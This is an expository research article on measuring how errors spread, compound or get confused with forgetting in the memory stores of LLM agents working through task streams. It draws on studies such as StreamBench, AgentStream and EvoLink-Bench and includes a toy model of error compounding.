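# Measuring how errors spread through the memory of agents that learn from a stream of tasks

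## How an agent's memory carries an error from one task to the next

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task in steps. At each step the model issues an action and reads the result, until the task ends. Carrying out a task does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, so the model by itself starts every task from the same point. Many developers therefore add a memory store, which is text that the agent keeps outside the weights between tasks. After each task, the agent writes down what it did and how it went. Before the next one, it looks up the entries, or records, that seem relevant. A task stream is a series of tasks that arrive one after another, with the store carried from each to the next.

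Reusing stored answers from earlier tasks lets an agent improve without retraining, but it also lets a mistake outlast the task on which the agent made it. The agent can use a wrong answer as a worked example for a later task, get that task wrong too, and store the new wrong answer.

### One task, from retrieval to storage

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) construct an example of how an agent's memory carries an error from one task to the next. The example takes place in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of a household in which an agent types commands and reads descriptions of what happened. The task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table.

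The agent begins by searching its store for similar tasks. A separate model, called an encoder, turns the new task description into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The agent compares this vector with that of each stored task by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The agent retrieves five records. The closest, at 0.92, is a failed attempt to heat a tomato and put it on the dining table, in which the agent tried to heat the tomato without picking it up first. The next two, at 0.88 and 0.86, also failed. In one, the agent put a potato on the table cold, and in the other, it never heated a mug because it searched cupboards and drawers for the microwave until it ran out of steps. The two successes, with an apple and a loaf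 of bread, come last at 0.82 and 0.75. Successes can rank below failures because cosine similarity compares only the task descriptions, not the outcomes of the attempts.

The agent then puts the retrieved records in the prompt, and the model acts. In the constructed example, where each record carries its true outcome, the agent turns the three failures into a short list of warnings and heats the egg in six steps. If the outcomes are missing, or the tomato attempt has a wrong one, that attempt serves as the best-matching demonstration of how to heat food. A model that imitates it will try to heat an egg it is not holding.

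When the attempt ends, something has to determine whether it succeeded. ALFWorld does this reliably because the simulator tracks whether, for example, a heated egg is on the table. Other settings have less reliable checks. In *EHRAgent*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing and running code, and that keeps code from past successes as examples for new questions. On MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care patients, the agent's code ran for 85.86% of questions and gave the right answer for 58.97%. A check that counted an attempt as successful whenever the code ran would have accepted a wrong answer in almost a third of those cases.

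Finally, the agent stores the task, its attempt and the judge's verdict in memory. An add-all policy stores every finished task, whether the attempt was right or wrong, while selective addition stores only what the judge accepts. The next task then begins with a slightly different memory.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) formalize the loop in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. The memory is a set of pairs (q₁, e₁), …, (q_N, e_N), each a past query with the agent's execution of it. For a new query q, the agent retrieves the K pairs whose queries are most similar to q, uses them as demonstrations, and produces an execution e. A rule π(q, e) then returns 1 to store the new pair or 0 to discard it. In their version of the hospital-records agent, K is 4 and the memory starts with 100 records. They match queries by cosine similarity, whereas Shi and colleagues counted the character edits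 that turn one question into another. Early in the stream, nearly every demonstration comes from the experimenters. By the end, under add-all, the agent's own records outnumber the starting records by more than twenty to one. What the agent does with a new question depends on these records, because agents tend to produce outputs like those in the records they retrieve when the tasks are similar. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency experience-following.

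### Trajectories and abstractions

A store holds two kinds of text, trajectories and abstractions. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations from one attempt at a task. An abstraction is a rule, summary or skill that a model writes from one or more trajectories. From the tomato trajectory, for example, a model might draw the abstraction "pick the object up before you heat it." Writing new abstractions or rewriting existing ones is called consolidation. Trajectories are long and full of detail that will never recur, but they accurately record what the agent did, even when it bungled the task. Abstractions are short and easy to reuse, but they can be false because each contains a guess about which actions mattered and where else they would apply.

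*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a false rule produced by ExpeL, a method that keeps a running list of rules drawn from past attempts. The rule covered ALFWorld tasks in which the agent must examine an object under a lamp. It stated that such a task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is at the lamp's location, "either on the surface or in your hand", but the agent has to hold the object. In one of the attempts behind the rule, the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil beside it on the desk, yet the episode ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil. The model that revised the rule was given this attempt and still added the clause about the surface. Later, on the task "look at vase under the desklamp", the agent switched on the lamp next to the vase, declared the task done and failed. Without memory, it had solved the same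 task in all three runs.

Lee and colleagues point out that such mistakes are easy to make because a trajectory has a single label, success or failure, for the whole attempt. You can't tell from the label which of twenty actions led to the outcome.

Abstractions also make an error harder to remove. When the agent follows a bad rule, the memory stores its attempt as a trajectory. A model that later draws lessons from that trajectory may write the bad rule again, even if someone has since deleted the original. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

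### Four readings of a falling score

Suppose an agent with a memory works through a thousand tasks and gets fewer of them right towards the end. Errors may be spreading through its memory, but the decline alone is consistent with at least four explanations, and each needs a different fix.

**Error propagation** occurs when a stored error changes the result of a later task that retrieves it. The vase is an example. Propagation does not require a growing store. Lee and colleagues built each store once, from training tasks, and then froze it. Across five memory methods, they collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They had a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare each failed run with a successful one. The judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, but only 70 of the 355 (20%) involved an item that was wrong.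 In the other traced cases, the item was sound, but the agent applied it outside its scope, misused it, or followed it when the store held a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures. These labels rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may differ from what produced the action.

Chance accounts for some of the untraced failures. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier memory-off runs, it failed 9.7% of the time. If the agent solves a task without memory but fails it with memory, that alone is therefore weak evidence of propagation.

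**Compounding** also requires the agent to store the new errors that its stored errors cause, so the share of wrong entries rises. This changes the slope of the performance curve across tasks. In a frozen store, if a fifth of the entries are wrong on the first task, a fifth are still wrong on the last, and the errors lower the whole curve without changing its slope. Compounding can happen only where the agent writes to its own store and wrong results get past the judge.

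**Forgetting** means that the agent loses useful records or that other records crowd them out. This can happen even when every record in the store is correct. If the egg-heating agent has since stored forty flawless attempts at chilling food and putting it on the dining table, a few of them may score above the apple record and push it out of the five that reach the prompt. *LifeMem* (2026) attributes losses in Synapse, an agent that retrieves past trajectories, to this kind of clutter, with the search returning irrelevant trajectories as tasks accumulate. In one of the task histories in *PATH-Bench* (2026), a retrieval system called HippoRAG-v2 gained 7.03 percentage points on new programming problems from its stored experience but lost 16.15 points on earlier problems through forgetting. The underlying model was frozen, so changes to its weights cannot explain the loss.

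Writers on agent memory do not always distinguish forgetting from the spread of errors. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, attributes the harm from unrestricted growth of the memory store to errors that propagate within it. That may be right in the cases it considers, but crowding would also make performance fall as the store grows. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) is more careful and lists retrieval noise, memory pollution and negative transfer (old experience that hurts on a new kind of task) as separate problems of a growing store.

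Harder tasks late in the stream will lower any agent's score, with or without a memory. Shi and colleagues sorted their MIMIC-III questions into four difficulty levels by the number of tables a solution involves. Their agent's success rate fell from 71.58% on the easiest level to 49.14% on the hardest. Without long-term memory, it fell by nearly the same amount, from 65.96% to 42.74%. Anyone who ran those questions in order of difficulty would see a decline of more than twenty points and could easily attribute it to the memory. Shuffling the tasks guards against this on average, but deployed agents do not receive shuffled tasks. To imitate a changing workload, Xiong and colleagues grouped their queries into three clusters by type and ran the clusters one after another. The performance curves differed between clusters.

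Several of these mechanisms can operate in one stream, and they can make each other worse. For example, a run of hard tasks produces more errors than usual, an add-all policy stores them, and the agent then does worse on the easy tasks that follow.

### A toy model of compounding

A simple model with invented numbers shows how errors compound and where the compounding stops. The agent's memory starts with 100 correct records, and all tasks are equally hard. For each task, the agent retrieves one record at random and stores its result, and it never deletes a record. It errs on 30% of tasks without memory, 20% after retrieving a correct record, and 70% after retrieving a wrong one, so a wrong record changes the error rate four times as much as a correct one.

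Write w for the wrong share of the store. The chance of an error on the next task is

0.2(1 − w) + 0.7w = 0.2 + 0.5w.

On the first task w is zero and the error rate is 20%, ten points better than with no memory. But one result in five is wrong, and it goes into the store. When the store holds n records, nw of them are wrong, and each task adds 0.2 + 0.5w wrong records on average. If we treat n as a continuous quantity, this gives

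d(nw)/dn = 0.2 + 0.5w, which simplifies to n · dw/dn = 0.2 − 0.5w.

With w = 0 at n = 100, the solution is

w = 0.4(1 − √(100/n)).

| Tasks completed | Records in store | Wrong share | Current error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 20% |
| 100 | 200 | 11.7% | 25.9% |
| 300 | 400 | 20% | 30% |
| 800 | 900 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 2,400 | 2,500 | 32% | 36% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 36% | 38% |

After 300 tasks the current error rate reaches 30%, which is the agent's error rate with memory turned off. From then on the agent would do better without the store. The error rate keeps rising, more and more slowly, and levels off at 40%. It stops there because a store that is 40% wrong leads to new results that are also 40% wrong, so adding them doesn't change the store's error rate.

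The same balance gives the general ceiling. Let b be the error rate after a correct record and a the error rate after a wrong one. A steady error rate e must satisfy e = b + (a − b)e, so

e = b / (1 − (a − b)).

The difference a − b is the extra chance of failure from retrieving a wrong record instead of a correct one, so it measures how strongly errors carry over. The ceiling equals b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + …, which in the example is 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40 points. The first 20 points are errors that the agent would make even if every stored record were correct. Another 10 are inherited from those errors, 5 are inherited from the inherited errors, and so on. If inherited errors never went back into the store, the series would stop after two terms, at 30%, the same failure rate as with memory off. In this example, propagation alone cancels the benefit of memory, and compounding makes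 the agent fail more often than it would without memory.

Small changes in a − b shift the ceiling considerably. If a equals b, wrong records still accumulate until they make up a fifth of the store, but the error rate stays at 20%. If the agent errs 50% of the time after a wrong record, the ceiling is 28.6%, below the memory-off rate of 30%, so memory still helps however long the stream is. If it errs 90% of the time, the ceiling is 66.7%. With b at 20%, the ceiling equals the memory-off rate when a − b is one third. The number of correct records at the start affects only the timing. If the store began with 1,000 of them, the error rate would cross the memory-off rate after 3,000 tasks and approach the same 40%.

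Most of these assumptions don't hold for real agents. Real agents retrieve several records by similarity, so one wrong record may do a lot of harm on tasks that resemble it and none on others. Still, the model shows fairly clearly what an experimenter has to measure besides the score.

A sound estimate of a − b compares results on the same task with a wrong record and with a correct one. Logs of past runs are a poor guide, because the tasks on which an agent retrieved a wrong record may have been harder to begin with. Wang and colleagues warn that in their own data, an agent may retrieve certain rules mostly on difficult tasks, which would make those rules look harmful whether or not they are. The experimenter also needs to measure the wrong share of the store by checking records against known answers at several points in the stream. If that share holds steady while the score falls, this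 suggests forgetting or harder tasks rather than compounding. Finally, the experimenter needs the memory-off rate, measured with the same model on the same tasks in the same order. It shows whether the tasks get harder over the stream, and it is the error rate that an agent with memory has to beat.

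## Running the same stream of tasks with memory on and off

An experimenter can test whether a memory store helps an agent by running the same task stream with the store and without it, then comparing the success rates. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) built *StreamBench*, which they describe as the first benchmark for doing this across a wide range of tasks. They shuffled each of seven existing datasets into a fixed order and gave the questions one at a time to three inexpensive models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. After each question, the agent learned whether its answer was right and could update its memory before the next one. The score is the share of right answers over the whole stream. The table gives the average over the three models on three of the datasets.

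| What the prompt contains besides the question | Python code (DS-1000) | Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | Database queries (Spider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (memory off) | 37.70 | 52.85 | 67.89 |
| A few correct examples prepared in advance | 33.33 | 60.98 | 68.55 |
| The agent's latest answers, right and wrong | 33.77 | 55.10 | 69.90 |
| Its answers to similar questions, right and wrong | 35.47 | 54.02 | 70.78 |
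| Its answers to similar questions, right ones only | 41.30 | 70.56 | 74.63 |

An agent that stored only its right answers beat the memory-off run on all seven datasets. Agents that also stored their wrong answers, each with a note that it was wrong, beat it on six and fell below it on Python code. The wrong answers may not have caused that drop, because correct examples prepared in advance lowered the Python score even more, by 4.4 points. Examples in a prompt can therefore do harm even when they are correct, so a lower score with memory on shows that the memory did harm but not that errors spread.

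The last two rows of the table are better evidence about wrong answers, because both agents look up similar questions. The score was 5.8 points lower on Python code and 16.5 points lower on diagnosis when the store held wrong answers as well as right ones. But each wrong answer that reaches the prompt takes the place of a right one, so part of the loss may come from having fewer good examples. Also, because every verdict in StreamBench is correct, no wrong answer can be stored as a right one, which removes the main way errors would compound.

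### What each control run isolates

Turning memory off removes everything that passes from one task to the next, which often includes more than the memory store. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. It uses five streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, ordered roughly from easy to hard. In the independent runs, the agent started every task afresh. In the sequential runs, it kept its earlier context, received an evaluator's feedback after each task, and wrote or revised skills, which are documents with instructions for later tasks.

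The sequential runs scored higher in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, with an average rise of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest rise was in healthcare, from 0.379 to 0.614 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Scores fell by 0.006 for GPT-4o in law and by 0.008 for Claude Opus 4.7 in mathematics.

Guan and colleagues also report a normalized score, which covers only the tasks on which both runs produced a valid output. By that measure, the average rise was 0.098 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.077 for GPT-4o and 0.058 for Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-4o's small loss in law becomes a gain of 0.070. The raw score is the safer guide to harm, because the normalized score excludes tasks where stored text makes the agent crash or return nothing, which can make a memory look better than it is.

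For two of the models and three of the domains, Guan and colleagues added a third kind of run, in which the agent kept its context and feedback but could not write skills. The average normalized scores were 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with context and feedback alone, and 0.582 with skills added, so nearly all of the gain in the sequential runs came from seeing earlier tasks and their verdicts. Skills did help on tasks with one exact answer, where runs with skills scored higher in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended answers, context and feedback alone did better in five of six. The third run is also needed when a score falls, to tell whether a bad skill or the accumulated context caused the drop.

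*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate condition, Frozen, between memory off and memory on. The Reset condition wipes the agent's files and state before every task. The Frozen condition keeps both but switches off the step in which an agent revises its memory after a task. The Evolving condition switches that step on, if the agent has one. Frozen minus Reset therefore estimates the value of keeping earlier work, and Evolving minus Frozen estimates the value of learning from it.

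The value of keeping earlier work depends heavily on the tasks. Half of the benchmark, called L1, covers facts and rules. In a typical L1 stream, the agent sees a rule once, such as a standard for grading evidence, and must apply it several tasks later without seeing it again. An agent whose state is wiped in between cannot know the rule. With the model GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent program OpenCode scored 45.31 on L1 under Reset and 81.68 under Frozen. On L2, which covers coding, data analysis and similar work, it scored 57.00 and 57.07. The memory-off rate is therefore a fair baseline only when each task can be solved without information from earlier ones. In a stream like L1, an agent could act on many false records and still easily beat the memory-off run, which lacks information the tasks require.

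Chen and colleagues' Frozen condition is looser than a frozen-memory run, since the agent keeps adding files and a wrong file can still affect later tasks. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the stricter test in *EvoDisco*. Each of their agents, all based on GPT-5-mini, worked through a stream once and wrote to its store. The researchers then froze the store and gave the agent held-out tasks. One agent used plain retrieval: it stored a written reflection on every attempt, successful or not, and looked up the closest ones by cosine similarity. It solved 70.0% of held-out household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 52.9% without memory. But it solved only 72.7% of held-out database tasks, compared with 84.9% without memory, or about 17 fewer tasks out of 139. Nothing entered the store during this test, so the harm came from text that was already there. That text may have been wrong, or correct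 but irrelevant.

An experimenter can also use certain tasks as probes. In Chen and colleagues' L2 streams, the agent practises a capability on several tasks and then meets an unseen probe task that needs it. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, an agent program called Adaptive Auto-Harness scored 1.23 points higher under Evolving than under Frozen across all 144 tasks, but 13.27 points higher on the 30 probes. The overall average combines tasks on which the agent is still collecting experience with tasks on which it could use that experience.

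Probes on earlier tasks measure forgetting. The experimenter reruns tasks from the start of the stream with the final store and compares the results with the original ones. Because the tasks are the same, a drop in performance can't be due to harder tasks, as it could be if performance fell over new tasks. *PATH-Bench* measured the loss on earlier problems with a test of this kind. If the store still holds the agent's own solutions to the repeated tasks, the agent can copy them, and the test is then a poor measure of whether its general lessons are still useful. Using variants of the earlier tasks avoids this problem.

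### Gains and losses by model and method

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They define the evolution gain as

Δ = Perf(M, Q, S) − Perf(M, Q, ∅),

where M is the model, Q is the task stream, S is the memory that the agent builds up along the way, and ∅ is an empty memory. A negative Δ means that the agent did worse with its accumulated experience than without it.

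The experiment uses 300 tasks, 50 from each of six benchmarks, including AppWorld (operating apps through code), Humanity's Last Exam or HLE (expert-level academic questions) and Tau2 (customer service for a telecom company). The tasks are arranged in three ways. In the isolated scenario, the agent starts each benchmark with an empty memory. In the sequential scenario, it carries one memory through all six benchmarks in a fixed order. In the interleaved scenario, tasks from all six arrive mixed together. Unlike the agents in StreamBench, these agents are never told whether an attempt succeeded. They have to judge that from what they can observe, so they can store a wrong result in memory as a success.

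Yan and colleagues tested five memory methods with each model in each scenario. The table shows Δ in percentage points, averaged over the five methods.

| Model | Memory off | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved | Combinations above memory off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 | 13 of 15 |

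Yan and colleagues conclude that an agent benefits from memory only if its model is capable enough. They suggest that when a model fails often, its memory fills with failed and half-right attempts, and it cannot draw useful lessons from them. This would be error propagation or something close to it.

The scores on individual benchmarks do not fit that explanation well. GPT-5.4 was weakest on HLE, where it solved 2% of the questions without memory, so its memory of HLE should have been full of failures. Yet all fifteen combinations of method and scenario raised its HLE score, to an average of 8.0%. On AppWorld it scored 44.6% without memory, and all fifteen combinations lowered its score, to an average of 38.7%. The HLE baseline is only one correct answer out of 50, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. Still, if stored failures were the main problem, memory would more likely have lowered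 the score on HLE than on AppWorld.

ContinualSkillBench gives another reason for doubt, because GPT-4o gained from working through the tasks in sequence even though it was by far the weakest model, scoring between 0.100 and 0.297 in the independent runs. One difference from AgentStream is that GPT-4o received an evaluator's feedback after every task. Perhaps a weak model can learn from experience but needs a reliable verdict on its work. This is a conjecture, since the two studies used different models and tasks, but an experimenter could test it by rerunning AgentStream with true verdicts.

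The method also matters, and its effect depends on the scenario. ACE writes its lessons into a body of instructions that goes into the prompt for every task. Averaged over the three models, it gained 2.28 points in the isolated scenario and lost 1.26 in the interleaved one. Three methods that retrieve only the entries relevant to the current task did best in the interleaved scenario, where A-Mem gained 2.22 points, ReasoningBank 1.79 and AutoSkill 0.72. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between domains. With ACE, a lesson about apps is in the prompt when the agent has to answer a physics question, while a retrieval step can leave it out. If this account is right, ACE's loss should be grouped with forgetting and clutter rather than with the spread of errors, because the lesson itself may be true.

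The best method for one model can be a poor choice for another. A-Mem was the best of the five methods on GPT-5.4 and the worst on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### An average that depends on one kind of task

With GPT-6.1 Terra on L2, the agent program Codex scored 56.18 in Chen and colleagues' Frozen condition and 59.64 in the Evolving condition, a gain of 3.46 points. But 50 of the 290 tasks involved building applications with D3, a JavaScript library for drawing charts, and on those the gain was 28.10 points. When Chen and colleagues left out the D3 tasks, Codex scored 1.68 points lower under Evolving than under Frozen. On 20 tasks about predicting who survived the Titanic, it scored 17.50 points lower under Evolving. Its score rose in ten of the 24 L2 streams, stayed the same in six and fell in eight.

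Both averages are correct, but the first is relevant to an agent that will spend a sixth of its time on D3, and the second to one that will never work on D3. Adaptive Auto-Harness and OpenCode, two other agent programs, also made their largest gains on D3, but their averages stayed positive without it. Adaptive Auto-Harness's average fell from +7.65 to +4.67, and OpenCode's from +6.17 to +1.59.

It is less clear that learning produced any of these gaps. Chen and colleagues audited the runs with two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, and found that three agent programs had no working step for learning after a task. The Evolving and Frozen conditions were meant to be the same for these programs, so the gaps between them serve as an accidental placebo test.

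| Model | Agent program without a learning step | Evolving minus Frozen, L1 | Evolving minus Frozen, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | +2.32 | +6.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | +4.97 | +7.72 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | +3.48 | −3.90 |
| GLM-5.3 | ZCode | +0.22 | +5.95 |

The gaps run from −3.90 to +7.72 points without any learning step. A fourth program, Hermes, does have a learning step, but its stored memory never changed in the audited records, yet with DeepSeek V4 Flash it scored 13.85 points higher on L2 under Evolving. Chance must account for some of this. Differences in setup may too, since Chen and colleagues combined runs from several versions of the software and could not certify that all of them had equal budgets. They therefore present their figures as descriptive. A gap of +3.46 or −1.68 is well within the range that their setup produced without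 learning.

The placebo test came about by accident, but it would be easy to include on purpose. An experimenter runs the memory-off condition twice and labels one of the runs "memory on". The gap between the two runs is the smallest difference the experiment can be trusted to detect.

### Cumulative and current rates

Many studies plot the success rate over all tasks so far. This cumulative curve is smooth and easy to read, but it is slow to show changes. In the toy model of compounding, the current error rate passes the memory-off rate of 30% after 300 tasks. The cumulative error rate is then only 26.7%, because it includes the good early results. It reaches 30% after 800 tasks, when the agent is failing a third of the time. If a benchmark stopped at 500 tasks and reported only the cumulative rate, memory would look helpful even though the agent had been doing worse with it than without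 it for 200 tasks.

The current rate can be calculated from a cumulative curve. Doubling the average gap after half of the stream and subtracting the average gap after a quarter gives the gap within the second quarter. For OpenCode with GLM-5.3 on L2, Chen and colleagues report cumulative gaps of +3.25 points after a quarter of the stream, −0.91 after half and −3.90 at the end. The gap was therefore about −5.1 points within the second quarter and about −6.9 within the second half.

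OpenCode with GLM-5.3 is one of the programs that had no learning step, so this decline cannot come from anything it learned, even though the agent starts ahead and falls further behind as its experience grows, as it would if errors were compounding. ZCode, which also had no learning step, shows the reverse pattern, with cumulative gaps of −3.12, +0.15 and +5.95, which could easily be mistaken for steady learning. Chen and colleagues chose these examples because their patterns were distinctive, so they are not typical, but they show that a trend in the gap can appear in a single pair of runs without memory causing it.

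Reporting the last part of the stream separately also shows the current state of a memory. Liu and colleagues do this for the last fifth of their streams. The table compares plain retrieval with no memory, in per cent and percentage points. The last column follows from their rates for the full stream.

| Benchmark | Tasks in last fifth | Memory off, last fifth | Plain retrieval, last fifth | Gap, last fifth | Gap, first four fifths |
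|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | about 711 | 58.6 | 69.1 | +10.5 | +2.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 100 | 31.0 | 28.0 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Operating system | 70 | 71.4 | 75.7 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Database | about 72 | 86.1 | 80.6 | −5.5 | −7.6 |

On ALFWorld, the benefit of memory grew as the stream went on, even though the store contained reflections on failed attempts as well as successful ones. An add-all policy therefore does not always make an agent decline. On the database tasks, memory hurt throughout, but the gap was no wider at the end than before, whereas compounding errors would be expected to widen it. The WebShop gap did widen slightly. However, the late deficit was only three tasks out of 100 on WebShop and four out of 72 on the database tasks, and these differences are too small to show whether either gap was growing or shrinking. The evidence that memory hurts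 on database tasks is stronger over the full stream, where plain retrieval solved about 26 fewer of the 361 tasks than the agent did without memory.

Storing only successes did not fix the problem on the database tasks. MemP, which writes a new procedure only after a successful attempt, solved 80.6% of the last fifth of the tasks, the same as plain retrieval. Liu and colleagues' own system, which learns when to merge, split or reconnect its records, tied with the memory-off agent at 86.1% on the database tasks and beat it on the other three benchmarks.

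Memory can also help consistently. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system of the same name on four benchmarks of terminal, software and web tasks, with four different models. In this system, a verifier model scores every attempt, and the score is stored with the record. The score influences whether the agent retrieves the record, which of two conflicting records survives, and when a record is archived. Averaged over five seeds, MemGuard had a higher success rate than an agent without memory and three other memory methods in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It also did better in all 16 than a control version that used the verifier only to decide what to store. The verifier had no access to the benchmarks' hidden answers, so memory can be useful even when the agent has to judge its own work. These results are averages over whole streams, so the benefit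 could fade towards the end without the averages showing it.

### Tasks that memory fixes and tasks it breaks

Memory can change the outcomes of many tasks even when the gap is near zero. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without memory and 62 with it. Memory may have helped it solve two more tasks and changed no other outcomes, or it may have helped it solve 14 more and caused it to fail 12 that it had solved without memory. In the first case, the developer can adopt the memory as it is. In the second, the memory needs repair, and the developer can start looking for bad records in those 12 tasks.

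Some of the 12 tasks would have failed anyway, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. An experimenter can estimate how many by repeating the memory-off run. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Compared with the first memory-off run | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second memory-off run | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Memory-on run | 14 | 12 | +2 |
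| Difference, roughly due to memory | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The repeat shows that chance alone accounts for six fixes and six regressions. Subtracting these from the observed 14 fixes and 12 regressions leaves about eight fixes and six regressions due to memory. Without the repeat, the experimenter would attribute twice as many regressions to memory as it caused. Six chance regressions among 60 solved tasks is close to the rate Lee and colleagues found when they reran their agent without memory.

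Separate counts also help show how certain the net figure is. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of the net change would be roughly the square root of the number of tasks that changed in either direction. With 14 fixes and 12 regressions, that is about five tasks (√26), so the true effect could easily be a loss despite the net gain of two. With two fixes and no regressions, the net gain is the same but the standard error is about 1.4 tasks.

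AgentStream contains a large-scale example of gains and losses that cancel. With GPT-5.4, the average change over the fifteen combinations was about −5.9 points on AppWorld and +6.0 points on HLE, which offset each other almost exactly in the overall score. A study of whether errors spread through the memory should therefore look at the AppWorld tasks, because the overall score doesn't show the loss there.

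A regression is a better lead than a low score because it identifies a task on which having memory made the outcome worse. To attribute the failure to a stored error, the experimenter still has to find the record that the agent retrieved, check whether it is wrong, and run the task again without that record.

### Task order and repeated runs

The order of the tasks can decide whether a memory helps or hurts. The agent draws on memories from early tasks for the rest of the stream, so early mistakes can affect more tasks than late ones. In a variant of the toy model, half of the 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard, with every error rate ten points lower than before on the easy tasks and ten points higher on the hard ones. Without memory, the agent fails 30% of the tasks in either order. With memory, it fails 26.9% if the easy tasks come first and 34.6% if the hard ones do.

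Guan and colleagues put easy tasks first, which is the favourable order if errors carry over, so their results may overstate what the same agents would gain from tasks in a random order or from a stream that begins with hard ones. In AgentStream's sequential scenario, the benchmarks always come in the same order, with AppWorld first and Tau2 last. A low score on Tau2 could reflect the 250 tasks stored before it or something about customer service, and only running the benchmarks in a second order could separate the two. Wu and colleagues shuffle the tasks to avoid a systematic order. Chen and colleagues vary the spacing. Some of their streams group tasks of one kind together, while others alternate between kinds or leave the probes until the end. The direct way to find out whether order matters for a particular agent is to run the stream from easy to hard and again from hard to easy, each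 time with its own memory-off run.

AgentStream also, in effect, runs the same experiment twice on AppWorld, which shows how much scores vary by chance. The agent starts AppWorld with an empty memory in both the isolated scenario and the sequential one, where AppWorld comes first, and Yan and colleagues kept the order of tasks within each benchmark the same. The scores from the two scenarios still differ by 1.4 points on average across the fifteen combinations of model and method, and by as much as 2.4, even though each score is an average of three runs. By comparison, the average losses that Yan and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 are all smaller than one point.

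The fifteen comparisons for each model also depend on one another. Yan and colleagues give a spread for every memory-on score but only a single figure for each model's memory-off score, which all fifteen comparisons use. If GPT-5.4's memory-off run was lucky, all fifteen would shift against memory together, and the eleven losses out of fifteen would reflect that one run rather than eleven separate findings.

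Task results within one stream are not independent either. Suppose the agent stores a bad record on task 20 and follows it on ten later tasks. All ten failures have the same cause, so a statistical test that treats them as separate observations will greatly overstate the certainty of the result. The spread between runs shows how strong this dependence can be. If the results of 50 tasks were independent, repeated runs would have a standard deviation of at most about seven points. For GPT-5.4 with A-Mem on Tau2, in the isolated scenario, three runs of the same 50 tasks in different orders averaged 50.0% with a standard deviation of 36.2 points. Something must have affected many tasks in a run at once. Good or bad records stored early in the run would do this, as would a technical fault that lasted for part of it.

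The whole stream is therefore the natural unit of evidence. An experimenter shuffles the tasks several times, runs each shuffle with memory on and off, and treats the gap between the two runs as a single observation. A few shuffles can establish little. If three shuffles gave gaps of +6, −1 and +4 points, the average would be +3, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −6 to +12.

A difference is more convincing when it appears consistently across many separate streams. On L1 with GPT-6.1 Terra, an agent program called Prime Agent scored 22.95 points higher under Evolving than under Frozen, and it did better in 19 of the 20 streams. On L2 it averaged 0.56 points lower under Evolving, doing better in eight streams and worse in 13. The L2 result could be chance, or a small loss that 24 streams are too few to confirm.

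## Do agents copy the records they retrieve?

A difference in results between runs with and without memory shows that memory had an effect, but not how. A wrong record can spread its error only if the agent uses it. An agent that copied its retrieved records would do about as well as those records, whereas one that read them but then worked everything out afresh would be little affected by their quality.

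Xiong and colleagues first presented their evidence for experience-following, agents' tendency to imitate records of similar tasks, in May 2025. They published a revised version in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

### Three agents and a synthetic one

The study covers three agents with very different outputs. The hospital-records agent writes code. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds from the car's state, its goal and its recent path, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. The network agent reads measurements such as packet rate and protocol for traffic from internet-connected devices, and labels the traffic as harmless or as one of 33 types of attack.

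| Agent | Tasks in the stream | Starting records | Records retrieved per task | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 | The right answer |
| Driving | 2,000 | 180 | 1 | An average distance of less than 2.5 from the recorded path |
| Network intrusion | 1,200 | 100 | 3 | The right label |

The driving agent is the simplest case for studying copying because its prompt contains only one past example. The original AgentDriver picked the three closest records and had a language model choose among them, but Xiong and colleagues used only the closest one. They used GPT-4o-mini for most runs and repeated some driving runs with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

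The ACL version adds a synthetic agent called RegAgent. *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (Ida, 2026), a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, describes the agent's task and gives the revised scores. RegAgent receives a list of numbers x and must predict y = w⊤x, a weighted sum whose weights w are hidden from it. It retrieves six records and succeeds if its prediction is within 1 of the right answer. Because the experimenter knows w, they can calculate the exact error in every record.

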